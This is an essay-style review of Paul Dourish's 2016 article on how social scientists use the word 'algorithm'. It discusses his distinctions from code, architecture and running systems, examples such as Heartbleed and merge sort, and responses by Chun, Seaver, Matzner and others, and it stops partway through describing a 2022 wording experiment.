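# Paul Dourish's "Algorithms and their others" (2016)

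## What the article is and the question it asks

Paul Dourish's *Algorithms and their others* is about the word "algorithm" and how social scientists use it. The eleven-page article appeared in August 2016 in *Big Data & Society*, an open-access journal, and reports no original experiments or fieldwork. Dourish is a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, who also has appointments in computer science and anthropology. His research lies between computer science and the social sciences. In the article, he uses "algorithm" as computer scientists do and compares it with related terms (automation, code, software architecture, the running system). He then asks what critics examine and what they miss when they study "the algorithm". He also discusses the opacity of systems that learn from data, and the calls to audit them.

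The article began as a lecture. In his acknowledgements, Dourish thanks Evelyn Ruppert for inviting him to give it, and audiences at Goldsmiths, in London, and at Aarhus University for their comments. The lecture was almost certainly the one announced in Goldsmiths' *Algorithms Rather Than What?* (2015), which has the same subtitle and starting point as the article. The older title is a blunter version of the article's question: if someone blames an algorithm for an outcome, what else could have been responsible?

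### A technical word in public use

Dourish recalls that in his student days algorithms were a matter for textbooks and exam papers. By 2016 newspapers were writing about the algorithms behind hiring, credit scores and even the temperature of offices. He sees "algorithm" as having become a common word for what was at issue in several older arguments. People were already worried about the data that online activity leaves behind, about stock-market programs trading at high speed without human intervention, and about companies such as Uber, which deploy drivers according to programmed responses to demand. In an interview with Andi Horvath of the University of Melbourne, *The social life of algorithms* (2016), Dourish described the "flash crash" of 2010 as a famous case in which US shares lost about a tenth of their value and regained it within half an hour, while trading programs bought and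 sold.

Academic work on algorithms grew alongside the press coverage, and scholars noticed that they did not all mean the same thing by the word. Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar then at Cornell University, wrote about the problem in *Keyword: Algorithm* (2016), an essay for a volume of digital keywords. In the abstract, he observes that software engineers often mean something quite simple by "algorithm", while the public means something hopelessly complex. He adds that social scientists are "more ready to proclaim the impact of algorithms than to say what they are".

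Gillespie's *Algorithm*, which he circulated online as a draft before publication, breaks systems such as search engines into parts to show how much the one word covers. The engineers begin with a model, a statement of the problem and the goal in terms a computer can handle. A computer can't handle "give people relevant results", so they substitute something measurable, such as a better chance that the user clicks on one of the first five links. The algorithm is the series of steps that then combines the scores quickly. Next the engineers need training data, which are examples that designers or earlier users have sorted, such as photographs with and without a face. They tune the system by adjusting weights and thresholds, including how much a word counts depending on where it appears in a web page. The last part is the application, the software on a server that does the work when a query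 arrives. Gillespie likens the algorithm to a story and the application to the printed book that contains it.

On this account, most of the choices that matter to a sociologist lie outside what engineers call the algorithm. Bubble sort and shell sort, for example, both put a list of words into alphabetical order, and engineers choose between them based on speed or memory use. A critic who kept strictly to the technical meaning of "algorithm" would have little to examine beyond that choice, because the question of why the list should be alphabetical at all is about the model.

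Most people who speak of "the algorithm" therefore mean the whole arrangement, including the people who built and tuned it. Gillespie calls this a synecdoche, a part that stands for the whole, and thinks it can be useful. A reporter can question what a system does to people without knowing which component did it, and can hold Facebook responsible by speaking of "Facebook's algorithm". But the same phrase can also shift responsibility away from the company by suggesting that a mechanism acted on its own, as Culture Digitally's *Keyword* (2016) notes in a summary of the essay. A writer who treats the arrangement as a single object also easily loses sight of the people inside it. Gillespie thinks whether to use the word this way depends on the writer's purposes. Dourish, who lists Gillespie among the colleagues whose conversations helped him develop his ideas, is stricter about how the word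 should be used.

### Wirth's formula

Dourish uses the title of a textbook to orient his discussion: *Algorithms + Data Structures = Programs*, by Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal. Dourish dates the book to 1975, but library and museum records give 1976. Wirth signed the preface in August 1975, which probably explains the difference.

Wirth belonged to a group of researchers who advocated structured programming, in which a programmer divides a problem into smaller problems, step by step, and divides the software the same way. This lets teams share the work and makes the program easier to analyze mathematically. In the preface, which he reprinted in *Algorithms and Data Structures* (1985), Wirth credits Edsger Dijkstra and C. A. R. Hoare with the founding contributions, but notes that the first papers he cites concentrated on the structure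 of algorithms. Large programs also involve complicated sets of data. A programmer cannot decide how to arrange the data without knowing which algorithms will work on them, and the choice of algorithm often depends on the arrangement. Wirth has the programmer refine both together, in small steps, until they fit the programming system at hand.

His introduction compares two ways of writing numbers. If one writes the number *n* as *n* strokes, one can add two numbers by putting their strokes side by side, whereas adding Arabic numerals requires rules that a child has to memorize. For large numbers, and for multiplication and division, Arabic numerals are easier, because the place value of each digit lets one break a big calculation into small ones. In the University of Melbourne interview, Dourish's favourite example of an algorithm for lay audiences is the long multiplication that children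 learn at school, which depends on place value and can't be done with rows of strokes.

The first of two lessons Dourish draws from the formula is that algorithms and programs are different things. A program may implement an algorithm, correctly or incorrectly. It is more than the algorithm because it also does other work, and less because it is subject to the constraints of a particular implementation, which the algorithm is not. In the abstract for the Goldsmiths lecture, he wrote that algorithms exist on paper, on blackboards and in talk, while programs exist in silicon, and that the two can change at different rates and come out of different kinds of process. A critic who confuses them may therefore misdate a change or misidentify its cause.

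The other lesson is that an algorithm has to be understood in relation to what surrounds it. Programmers encounter algorithms alongside data structures, programs and running processes. These are the "others" of Dourish's title, and he wants to describe the algorithm by how it differs from them. He insists that he is not reducing the algorithm to these relations, since he wants to know how it comes to play its particular role.

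The formula supports the second lesson better than the first. Wirth's equation has only two terms on the left, with no separate term for the error checks, log files and network connections that Dourish later counts as part of the program but not the algorithm. That part of the argument is Dourish's own and depends on his examples.

### The technical sense as a members' term

Dourish defines an algorithm, in computer science terms, as "an abstract, formalized description of a computational procedure". Bubble sort, for example, goes through a list from the start, compares each item with the next, and swaps the two if they are in the wrong order. It then goes through the list again, stopping one place earlier each time, until nothing is left to compare. This description is formalized because each step is definite enough for a machine to carry out. It is abstract because it doesn't specify a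 programming language or a computer, and it works equally well on names, dates or prices. One can also calculate, without running it, that a list of *n* items needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten items and 499,500 for a thousand.

Computer scientists sort algorithms into types by such properties. Numerical algorithms produce numbers as answers to equations, combinatorial ones count and enumerate, and probabilistic ones give results within stated bounds of certainty. Many have names, like QuickSort or Dijkstra's algorithm, so that professionals can refer to the same algorithm across many programs.

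Dourish offers this definition as an account of what practitioners mean by the word, not as the truth about algorithms. He calls "algorithm" a members' term, which is a word studied in the sense it has for a particular group, or its "emic" sense in anthropology. The group here is computer scientists, software designers and people who work in machine learning, and Dourish proposes to study their vocabulary as an ethnographer would study any other community's. As evidence that the word has definite limits, he points out that "I do algorithms" means something different to people in the field from "I'm a data scientist".

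Dourish says he is not seeking the essence of algorithms, and he endorses a warning by Daniel Neyland, who studies algorithmic systems ethnographically, against assuming they have one. Dourish writes that social engagements, rather than technology, determine the limits of the term. If the profession came to use the word differently, the definition would have to change.

His definition is therefore a claim about how a group of people talk, which observation could show to be wrong. The article provides little observation. Dourish relies on his own training and on textbooks and research papers, where people choose their words most carefully. Gillespie reports that even the designers of algorithms move between the narrow meaning and the broad one, and the anthropologist Nick Seaver later disagreed with Dourish on this point. Dourish is no stricter when he speaks in public. The announcement of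 a lecture he gave in Melbourne, University of Melbourne's *Public lecture*, says that algorithms dispatch taxis and evaluate people's creditworthiness, which are jobs for whole systems. None of this refutes him, since a word can have both a precise professional sense and a loose one, but it does make "what practitioners mean" a less settled standard than the article suggests.

### Two reasons for precision

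Dourish gives two reasons why social scientists should respect the professional sense of "algorithm." The first, which he calls ethnographic responsibility, is that researchers who study a community should pay attention to its terms and learn what its members use a word for before using it for their own purposes. This is ordinary good practice for ethnographers and hard to object to, but a lawyer or a journalist might reply that they aren't doing ethnography.

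The second reason is practical politics. Social scientists who write about Big Data generally want to change something, and Dourish thinks that critiques that define key words in their own way are "unlikely to hit home". This is a prediction about readers, and he cites no critique that failed because of its vocabulary. Gillespie offers some indirect support, noting that many designers seem surprised when sociologists take an interest in their work. The designers look for social values in the algorithm narrowly understood and find few there, while the sociologists have the whole system in mind. This difference could well make conversation between them unproductive.

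The prediction holds, at best, for engineers, who may dismiss a complaint about "the algorithm" when the fault lay in the training data. Legislators and newspaper readers probably will not, and for them the broad sense has the advantage Gillespie describes of tying a result to the company behind it. Dourish writes about critiques being effective where critics hope to bring about change. Some of those places are outside the profession, and he gives no reason to prefer the technical sense there.

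Dourish considers whether scholars should stop using the word "algorithm" and decides that it still has value. He also thinks that if social analysts used the word only as engineers do, they would miss the many other elements among which algorithms arise. He therefore accepts that authors may give the word a new meaning, provided that they know when they are doing so and consider the consequences.

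### Chun's objection

Wendy Chun, a media theorist then at Brown University, had already argued against looking to computer science for a secure foundation in *On “Sourcery,” or Code as Fetish* (2008). The paper discusses source code, the text that programmers write, and scholars who treat it as the hidden cause of everything a computer does. A computer can't run source code until another program translates it, and the translation changes more than the notation. Adding 1 and 2 in the assembly language of one processor, a level above the machine's own code, takes five instructions: load one number, load the other, add them, store the result, and finish. Even these work only if the circuits keep their timing. Chun argues that source code becomes a source only after the fact, when a network of machines and people has made it effective.

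She calls this mistake fetishism, a term she takes partly from Marx, who argued that people under capitalism see relations between human beings as relations between things. People similarly worship source code as a magical cause, she says, when the power lies in social and mechanical relations. She denies that better knowledge is a cure. Programmers know that source code does not run by itself but treat it as though it did, just as people who use money know there is nothing magical about it but act as if there were.

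The objection applies to Dourish with some force, because an algorithm is a step further from the machine than source code. Dourish takes Chun to be warning that purely technical accounts can hide the social and cultural practices that bring technical objects to life. He accepts the point but replies that ethnographic responsibility and practical politics still require scholars to use the word "algorithm" with some precision. He adds that there is more to say about algorithms than the technical meaning covers.

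Dourish's reply is rather brief. It repeats his two reasons and does not address Chun's claim that knowledge leaves the fetish in place. His treatment of "algorithm" as a members' term offers a better answer. A scholar who studies how programmers use the word is studying one of the practices that Chun wants to keep in sight, and does not claim to have found the real cause of what a computer does. But Dourish may not keep to this position, because when he separates the algorithm from code and from the running system, he also makes claims about how software works.

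## The conceptual argument: algorithm, automation, code, architecture and running system

Dourish discusses automation, program code, software architecture and the running system in turn, using different examples. Merge sort, which is not one of his examples, can illustrate all four.

Merge sort is a standard way to sort a list. It takes only a few lines to write in pseudo-code, an informal notation that resembles a programming language but isn't one. The algorithm returns a list with a single item unchanged. It cuts a longer list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller. A million items can be halved about 20 times before only single items are left, and each round of merging takes at most a million comparisons, so the whole sort takes about 20 million comparisons, while bubble sort would need about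 500 billion.

### Automation

In the loosest use that Dourish considers, "algorithm" refers to a whole regime of digital control, such as credit scoring, the surveillance of public places or plagiarism detection. An institution collects, stores and processes data on a large scale, then acts on the results with legal or commercial authority. Dourish traces this kind of management back to Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating machines, and Frederick Taylor, who applied scientific methods to supervising factory work. He counts it among the most important subjects for political analysis, but argues that equating it with algorithms makes it harder to find out what the algorithms contribute.

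Suppose a housing office gives each applicant a score, uses a computer to sort the scores with merge sort, and offers flats to the applicants with the highest scores. An applicant who complains about "the algorithm" probably objects to how the office calculates the score or to the lack of any appeal, not to merge sort.

The sorting method could matter in one situation, when applicants have equal scores. Merge sort, as programmers usually write it, keeps those applicants in their previous order, but QuickSort generally does not, so switching from merge sort to QuickSort could change who gets the last flat. A critic would notice this only by treating the sorting as one part of the system, which is what Dourish recommends.

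### Code

Turning an algorithm into code can be fairly easy, but Dourish's first point about code is that recovering the algorithm from it is hard. Programmers have to recover the algorithm when they take over someone else's software, and so do the parties to a patent dispute when they argue over whether a program uses a protected algorithm.

Lucas Introna's *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality* (2016), which Dourish draws on, contains an accidental example of code that fails to implement its algorithm. It prints a bubble sort of about twenty lines of C++, meant to arrange numbers from largest to smallest, but the outer loop stops one pass too early. Given the list 1, 2, 3, the program goes through it once and returns 2, 3, 1. The mistake doesn't harm Introna's argument, but it is easy to overlook even though bubble sort is one of the simplest algorithms.

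Dourish also observes that an algorithm that looks like a single object in a textbook may be scattered through a program in fragments, mixed with pieces of other algorithms. The same algorithm takes different forms in different languages and on different machines. A programmer who writes merge sort in C has to reserve memory for the merged list and release it afterwards, which the pseudo-code does not mention. A Python programmer would normally call the language's built-in sorting function, so the steps would be in code that somebody else wrote.

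His last point is that much of a program is not part of any algorithm. The housing office's program has to open the file of applicants, deal with a missing file or a blank score, save the result and record what it did in a log. The lines that carry out merge sort might be a small fraction of the program. Dourish calls the rest a "penumbra" of operations around the core. He grants that all of it is algorithmic in the sense that someone specified it formally in advance, but says that professionals do not mean this by "algorithm".

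### Heartbleed and the rest of the program

Dourish's best-known example of code that failed to implement an algorithm correctly is Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. OpenSSL is a code library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, which Dourish cites, that the fault exposed private memory on 24 to 55 percent of popular sites with encrypted connections.

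The fault was in a minor feature called the heartbeat. One computer sends another a short message to check whether it is still there, and the other sends the content back. The message includes the length of its content. OpenSSL sent back as many bytes as the stated length, without checking that the message contained that many. An attacker could therefore send a few bytes, give their length as 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the server's secret keys. The OpenSSL team fixed the fault by adding a check that discards such messages.

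Whether this was a faulty implementation of an algorithm depends on whether the length check is part of the algorithm. Dourish lists error-checking among the things that programs do and algorithms leave out. By that standard, the programmers omitted the check from the penumbra of other operations around the algorithm, and the error was not in the algorithm itself.

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) supports Dourish's reading, because it requires the receiver to discard any message whose stated length is too large. The specification appeared in February 2012, a month before OpenSSL released a version with the heartbeat feature. In a later copy of the code, hosted by the standards body ETSI, a comment beside a length check cites the relevant section of the specification.

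But a specification is not quite an algorithm. Juan Duran, a philosopher of science, treats specifications, algorithms and computer processes as separate units of analysis. Seggelmann and his co-authors specify what a receiver must do with each message and leave programmers to work out how. They give no procedure for copying bytes and do not discuss what lies next to a message in memory. The danger of exposing that neighbouring data came from C, the language of OpenSSL, which lets a program read past the end of a stored message where many other languages would stop it with an error. The programmers broke a rule in the specification, and their mistake leaked data because the platform did not block the read. Heartbleed therefore illustrates Dourish's remarks on platforms and the penumbra better than the point he cites it for.

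A fault that Apple repaired in February 2014 would have been a better example for Dourish. When an iPhone or a Mac connected to a secure site, its software was supposed to verify a signature proving that the site held the right secret key. In ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), the security engineer Adam Langley traced the fault to a duplicated line that made the program jump to the end of the procedure. The program skipped the verification and reported success. Verifying the signature was the whole purpose of the procedure, so nobody could dismiss the missing step as housekeeping.

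Heartbleed does support Dourish's claim that it is hard to tell from code what procedure it implements. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, found that nearly all the tools that search code for weaknesses had failed to detect it, although it was a well-known type. Tools that measure how much of a program the tests have run could not have helped, because they only measure code that exists. A human reader has a similar problem, because seeing that a check is missing requires knowing that it should be there.

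Even experts who studied OpenSSL afterwards got it wrong. Two researchers reported that its memory system divided large blocks in a way that would have hidden the fault from some testing tools, but Wheeler and another engineer later went through the code and concluded that it did not. Reading code can still reveal faults, since a team at Google discovered Heartbleed during a source code review.

Dourish ends his article by asking researchers to pay more attention to the parts of systems that people program but that algorithm designers do not concern themselves with. He includes chance interactions between systems that nobody designed to work together, such as different flows of traffic on one network. He wants to reach technical readers, but he also argues that scholars who talk only about algorithms leave out the work needed to make them function. Maintaining OpenSSL is a good example of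 such work. According to Wheeler, only one person was working on it full time when Heartbleed came to light.

A computer scientist might object that a length check is a small algorithm too, and Dourish concedes that some of the penumbra could be expressed as algorithms. His boundary therefore reflects what professionals pay attention to. They name, publish and analyze merge sort, but not a check that a file exists. This is consistent with his treatment of "algorithm" as a members' term, but it means that the boundary can differ between groups of professionals. The designers of the heartbeat thought the length check important enough to write down, but a programmer may have seen it as one check among hundreds.

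### Architecture and Introna's cut

Large programs have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. Engineers keep them manageable by dividing them into modules that communicate in limited ways, an arrangement they call the architecture. Different people may write the modules, which may run on different computers in different organizations. An algorithm can be spread across several modules.

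Dourish's example is the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the rules by which two computers exchange a stream of data over the Internet. If computers send more than the lines can carry, the network becomes congested. In 1988 Van Jacobson published an algorithm to prevent this, in which the sender speeds up gradually and slows down sharply when data go missing. Dourish considers it crucial to the growth of the Internet. The algorithm governs how two computers behave, but they probably run code by different authors and may belong to organizations that keep their code private. He concludes that the algorithm is hard to locate in the running system.

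Dourish somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of locating congestion control. The sending computer decides when to speed up or slow down, while the receiver mainly reports what has arrived. The Linux operating system even keeps several congestion control algorithms in separate files named after them. Neither computer contains the result, an uncongested network, because that depends on the behavior of many other senders.

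Merge sort shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose four machines each sort a quarter of the million items and a fifth merges the results. The total is still about 20 million comparisons, roughly 18 million on the four machines and 2 million on the fifth. If the fifth belongs to another company, an inspector who examines that machine will find only a program that merges sorted lists. The programmers also have to decide what happens if a machine fails to respond, which the pseudo-code does not cover.

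Dourish describes this situation using the idea of an "agential cut", which Introna borrows from Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher. A cut marks one thing off from a larger process. For Barad, things do not have boundaries before such cuts, so the cut helps to make the thing what it is.

Introna applies this to his bubble sort. One line compares two numbers. The program compares them in order to swap them, swaps them in order to sort the list, and sorts the list so that, for example, someone can give an award to the highest score. "Comparing", "sorting" and "giving an award" are all correct descriptions of what is being done. The description chosen also affects who or what counts as the actor, which could be the code, the processor, the programmer or a manager.

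Dourish concludes from this that "the algorithm" may "dissolve into nothing" when an investigator examines a system's individual pieces. He wants researchers to study how people come to identify parts of a running system as an algorithm, and what they achieve by doing so.

Introna says one can make such cuts "more or less arbitrarily", which is hard to reconcile with Dourish's wish that critics respect the cut engineers make. Dourish doesn't discuss this conflict, but the housing office example suggests a reply. Engineers treat the sorting method as separate because they can replace it without changing the scores or the offer letters. Their cut is therefore not arbitrary, although it helps little in deciding who should answer to a rejected applicant.

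### The running system

Dourish calls an algorithm's existence as a system on particular machines and networks its "materialization". Only an implementation takes a measurable time. When computer scientists call an algorithm fast, they are describing how its number of steps grows with the amount of data. On a machine that makes 10 million comparisons a second, merge sort needs 2 seconds for a million items. At a billion comparisons a second, it needs 0.02 seconds. A website that could once sort the list only occasionally can now use the same algorithm to sort it afresh for every visitor. The choice of algorithm still matters, since bubble sort would take almost 14 hours on the slower machine and more than eight minutes on the faster one.

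One of Dourish's examples is the design of nuclear weapons. Countries that have given up test explosions try out new warheads in computer simulations. Faster computers make new simulations practical, which opens up new design possibilities without new algorithms. Dourish also suggests that credible simulations may have made the test-ban treaties possible.

He also mentions attacks that try every possible password. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters. Trying them all takes about eight months at ten thousand guesses a second, or three and a half minutes at a billion a second.

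The nuclear example has two weaknesses. Dourish writes of "the simulation – the algorithm" as if they were the same, but by his own definition a simulation is a program, which contains many algorithms and much else. He also assumes that its designers can move it to a faster computer unchanged. Supercomputers gain much of their speed by using many processors at once, and programmers often have to reorganize the work to use them, as in the version of merge sort for five machines. Password guessing is a safer example because programmers can divide the guesses among any number of processors without changing the method.

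### Two later proposals

Dourish's comparisons break the subject into parts, but he doesn't explain how to connect those parts to the political questions that got people talking about algorithms. Tobias Matzner, a professor of digital cultures at Paderborn University, tries to do this in *Algorithms as complementary abstractions* (2024, first published online in 2022). He sees two opposing tendencies in research. Some scholars use the word "algorithm" for very different developments, while others look so closely at data sets, software libraries and interfaces that they lose sight of what algorithms seemed to do. Matzner proposes treating the algorithm as a relation between the abstract and the concrete, neither of which can be understood alone.

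Lukas Griessl, who reviewed Matzner's book on the same theme in *Science & Technology Studies* in 2025, gives the example of the relation between the originality score of a student's essay and the "neoliberal university". Griessl writes that Matzner finds Antoinette Rouvroy and Ted Striphas too general, and thinks Luke Munn and Nick Seaver reduce algorithms to their components or to human decisions. Dourish, who is on neither list, also wants to study the algorithm through its relations, though he might seem to belong with Munn and Seaver. He covers much of the same ground as Matzner, who pairs algorithms with material conditions, data, code and interfaces.

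Matzner and Dourish differ on whether an algorithm stays the same when its surroundings change. In Griessl's summary, Matzner holds that algorithms become something different in each relation. For Dourish, merge sort is the same algorithm whether it takes 2 seconds or 0.02, which has the advantage of making it possible to explain the change in speed by the hardware. But Dourish also asks how people come to identify algorithms as the same in different settings, rather than treating sameness as a natural fact. Matzner's approach offers more on automation, because Dourish calls the politics of automation important but says little about how studying algorithms would contribute to it.

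More basically, the term "algorithm" may not suit current AI at all. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, a commentary from November 2024, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) point out that in computer science an algorithm has a definite start and end. They argue that by the early 2010s critics were already using the word loosely for any predictable procedure, and applying it to systems without a definite start and end.

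Offert and Dhaliwal also question the way critics use a system, see it fail and blame the algorithm. They think this inference works only if the same input always produces the same output. But a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time, and companies constantly test different versions of a website on different users, so a second attempt may involve a different system.

They suggest "pipeline" as an alternative, at least as a heuristic. In current AI, streams of data feed into training, and several models and databases may contribute to a single result. Another advantage of the word is that AI engineers use it themselves.

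Dourish could accept much of this. He also thinks critics stretch the word "algorithm", and "pipeline" is a members' term of the kind he wants them to take seriously. But a system with variable output can still be an algorithm in the technical sense, since he lists probabilistic algorithms among the standard types. Strictly requiring a fixed end point is also narrower than professional usage. Network engineers call congestion control an algorithm, though it runs for as long as a connection lasts.

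"Pipeline" is also imprecise. Offert and Dhaliwal use it for data preparation, the way a processor handles instructions, and chains of models, which engineers would keep apart. In Dourish's terms, it is closest to architecture because it describes how the parts of a system connect without specifying what each part computes. If the housing office replaced its scoring formula with a pipeline of AI models, it would still need to sort the scores and could keep using merge sort.

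## Evidence from fieldwork and experiments on how people use the word

Near the end of his article, Dourish suggests that researchers could set aside the question of what an algorithm is and study what computer scientists, software engineers and system developers do with the idea, including when and for whom they invoke algorithms, trade them, boast about them or disparage them. His model is Eric Livingston's 1986 study of mathematicians at work, which treated proofs as things that people write on blackboards, demonstrate in conversation and build careers on, and not only as abstract truths. An ethnographer could, for example, sit in on a design meeting and note what the engineers call "the algorithm". Such fieldwork would also test Dourish's own account of professional usage. He mentions Adrian Mackenzie, Daniel Neyland and Nick Seaver as researchers who had already begun this kind of work.

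*Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms* (Schinkel 2023), a survey for the *Annual Review of Anthropology*, lists Dourish's article and two by Seaver as programmatic texts for anthropological studies of algorithms. Dourish's call for precision had less success. Schinkel opens with a technical definition but dismisses it as little help to social scientists or anyone else, and he doubts that everyone who studies algorithms is referring to the same things. He also cites Dourish for the idea of an "algorithmic culture" in which algorithms shape cultural products, though this is hardly Dourish's subject, despite the phrase appearing in his subtitle. Meanwhile, Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford University, had urged researchers to stop thinking of algorithms as neatly bounded technical objects.

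### Seaver among the engineers

Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University, began studying the makers of music recommenders, the systems that pick the next song on a streaming service, in about 2010. Company lawyers were nervous about letting him in. He recalls in a podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *Slaps Roof of Algorithm*, that he went to research conferences and interviewed some of the same people over several years before a company he calls Whisper gave him a three-month internship. At first he didn't think his project was about algorithms, because the public was not yet talking about them.

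In *Algorithms as culture* (2017), published in the same journal as Dourish's article, Seaver argues that engineers may give a single, tidy definition when asked and still use the word in several ways at work. Carrigan, in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, summarizes the finding that people who built recommenders used "algorithm" vaguely, for various properties of the whole system. A passage quoted in Quartz's *The biggest buzzword in Silicon Valley doesn't make any sense* describes whiteboard sessions, group troubleshooting and hackathons in which the word sometimes included teams of people and their decisions. According to Schinkel, Seaver also showed that developers often could not point to an object when an ethnographer asked to see the algorithm.

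Seaver's evidence, of a kind that Dourish's article lacks, counts against any suggestion that professionals always use the word narrowly. It counts less against Dourish's own claim that the term has "some precision" for members of the profession, because people who speak loosely in a meeting may still distinguish an algorithm from a program when they need to. Seaver's evidence also comes from one industry. A music recommender is a large system that engineers adjust all the time, so it may be unusually hard to say where the algorithm stops. People who design encryption methods might well talk differently.

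*What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (Seaver, 2018) describes how Brad, an engineer at Whisper, adjusted the software that turns a song or an artist into an endless playlist. He would change the weight of a feature such as tempo or popularity, enter some music and listen to the playlist. If he liked it, he asked a teammate to listen, then the whole team and its product manager. The new settings went next to the rest of the company and small groups of users, and finally to everyone. Anyone who heard an obviously out-of-place song along the way could send the team back to work.

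The scene illustrates why an anthropologist would want a broad object of study, since people's listening does much to determine the next song, but it does not show what Brad himself meant by "algorithm".

### Algorithms as multiples

Seaver concludes that critics should not match their usage to that of computer science. He prefers to treat algorithms as "multiples", a term from the philosopher Annemarie Mol, who argues that people "enact" different versions of a thing through what they do with it. In an interview, Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), he says he starts by defining an algorithm as whatever someone says it is.

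Seaver's example is a dating website. A user has a theory about how the site finds matches and behaves accordingly. Even if the theory is wrong, the behavior goes into the data, and the engineers have to allow for it when they next revise the system, so a mistaken user still helps to change the algorithm. He thinks no part of this process can be singled out as the real algorithm that has the social consequences.

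Dourish gives a similar example. Twitter's list of trending topics influences what people search for and repost, which in turn influences the list. But he describes this as a feedback loop between an algorithm and its data, so we can ask which of the two changed. On the dating site, a user's odd behavior changes the data at once, while the matching procedure stays the same until an engineer rewrites it. Seaver's description has the advantage of drawing attention to users' beliefs, which a critic who looked only at the technical algorithm would have no reason to ask about.

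A case from Seaver's 2018 essay shows why the choice matters. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled a picture of him and a friend, both African American, as containing gorillas. He complained publicly, and the label was gone by the next day. Seaver argues that nobody can explain the label's removal without talking about the people at Google who investigated the problem and chose a remedy. He adds in a note that, according to a later report, the engineers had stopped the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. Although the fix was crude, Seaver counts it as a change in how "the algorithm" works.

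In Dourish's vocabulary, a block on certain labels would be part of the program around the image-recognition method, and it doesn't by itself make the method better at recognizing people. This seems useful for judging whether Google solved the problem or hid it. Seaver tells his readers this too, but his use of the word "algorithm" doesn't help them see it.

### Who enforces the definition

Seaver thinks definitions cause so much trouble because enforcing them is, as he told Social Science Space, "really more about maintaining social boundaries" than about accuracy. Engineers can use "algorithm" loosely among themselves and nobody reacts, but if an anthropologist does the same, they may take it as proof that the anthropologist doesn't know the subject. Anthropologists can also enforce definitions this way, by telling outsiders that they don't understand "culture".

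Schinkel turns this argument back on Seaver. He doubts that calling algorithms "culture" solves the problem of definition, because anthropologists have no precise definition of culture either and use the word mainly to mark out their own territory.

Seaver's observation partly supports Dourish, who predicted that critics who define key words for themselves would fail to persuade. Dourish's warning was right if engineers dismiss outsiders over vocabulary. But on Seaver's account the engineers' real concern is who belongs, so a critic who learned to use the word correctly might then meet some other objection. The reception of Seaver's own article fits either view. His impression, not based on a count of readers, is that people on the more humanistic side of technology companies liked it, while his approach does not work well for software engineers, who have a reputation for liking strict definitions.

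Dourish and Seaver are closer than their titles suggest. In his abstract, Seaver argues against "some" unnamed scholars who would have critics adopt the computer science definition. Dourish says explicitly that he is not giving that definition authority, and he asks for the sort of fieldwork that Seaver did. A reader's notes on the blog inkdroid (2018) present Seaver as agreeing with Dourish that "algorithm" means different things to different people. They still disagree about how far to rely on professional usage. Dourish thinks critics should know it and depart from it only on purpose, while Seaver thinks it varies too much among professionals to serve as a reference point and excludes what critics care about.

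### A definition from 2026

Computer scientists have not settled on a formal definition either. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, criticizes the best-known attempts, arguing that Yuri Gurevich's does not explicitly separate algorithms from programs, and that Yiannis Moschovakis's applies only to recursive functions and does not adequately address how programs represent data.

Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow is labeled with an operation on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if it results from replacing every arrow with a smaller program that performs the named operation.

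He illustrates this with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Another version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction, as in 48 − 18 − 18 = 12. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but a program that finds remainders by long division implements only the remainder version. The two algorithms therefore overlap but are not identical, and a single program can implement many algorithms at once.

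Merge sort, another of his examples, shows how much a professional name can leave unspecified. Seiller's version deals the items alternately into two lists instead of cutting the list in the middle. Suppose three applicants to the housing office, Ana, Ben and Carla, have equal scores and are listed in that order, and there are two flats. If the program cuts the list in the middle, the order doesn't change, and Ana and Ben get the flats. If it deals them out, Ana and Carla go into one list and Ben into the other. The merging step takes from the first list when scores are equal, so the order becomes Ana, Carla, Ben, and Ben gets no flat. Computer scientists call both procedures merge sort, so a critic who wanted to explain why Ben missed out would have to be more precise than the profession usually is.

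In another respect, Seiller's work supports Dourish. Seiller requires any adequate definition to distinguish algorithms from the programs that implement them, and then looks for mathematics that does so. The distinction was evidently clear enough to guide him before he had formalized it.

Seiller also admits that mathematics alone does not settle what counts as an algorithm. Formally, the complete list of matrices that make up a neural network could count as one. He objects that this would not be informative, because an algorithm should also be a description that people can understand and communicate, and it should be much shorter than the program. Most large programs have no such description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but only 2⁵⁰⁰ of 500 bits. Engineers do not pick neural networks at random, so a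 trained network may still have one. But if what counts as an algorithm depends partly on what people can do with a description, Dourish was right that technology alone does not determine what the term covers.

### Two experiments on wording

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested what happens when a writer chooses one word over another, which none of the evidence above shows. They recruited members of the public, most of them in the United Kingdom, through the online platform Prolific.

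In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", with no description of any system. They then rated the thing it named on six properties. The choice of term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in ratings of familiarity and 36 percent for tangibility, but only 18 percent for competence, 14 percent each for controllability and human-likeness, and 11 percent for complexity. On a five-point scale, "algorithm" scored 3.74 for competence and "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01.

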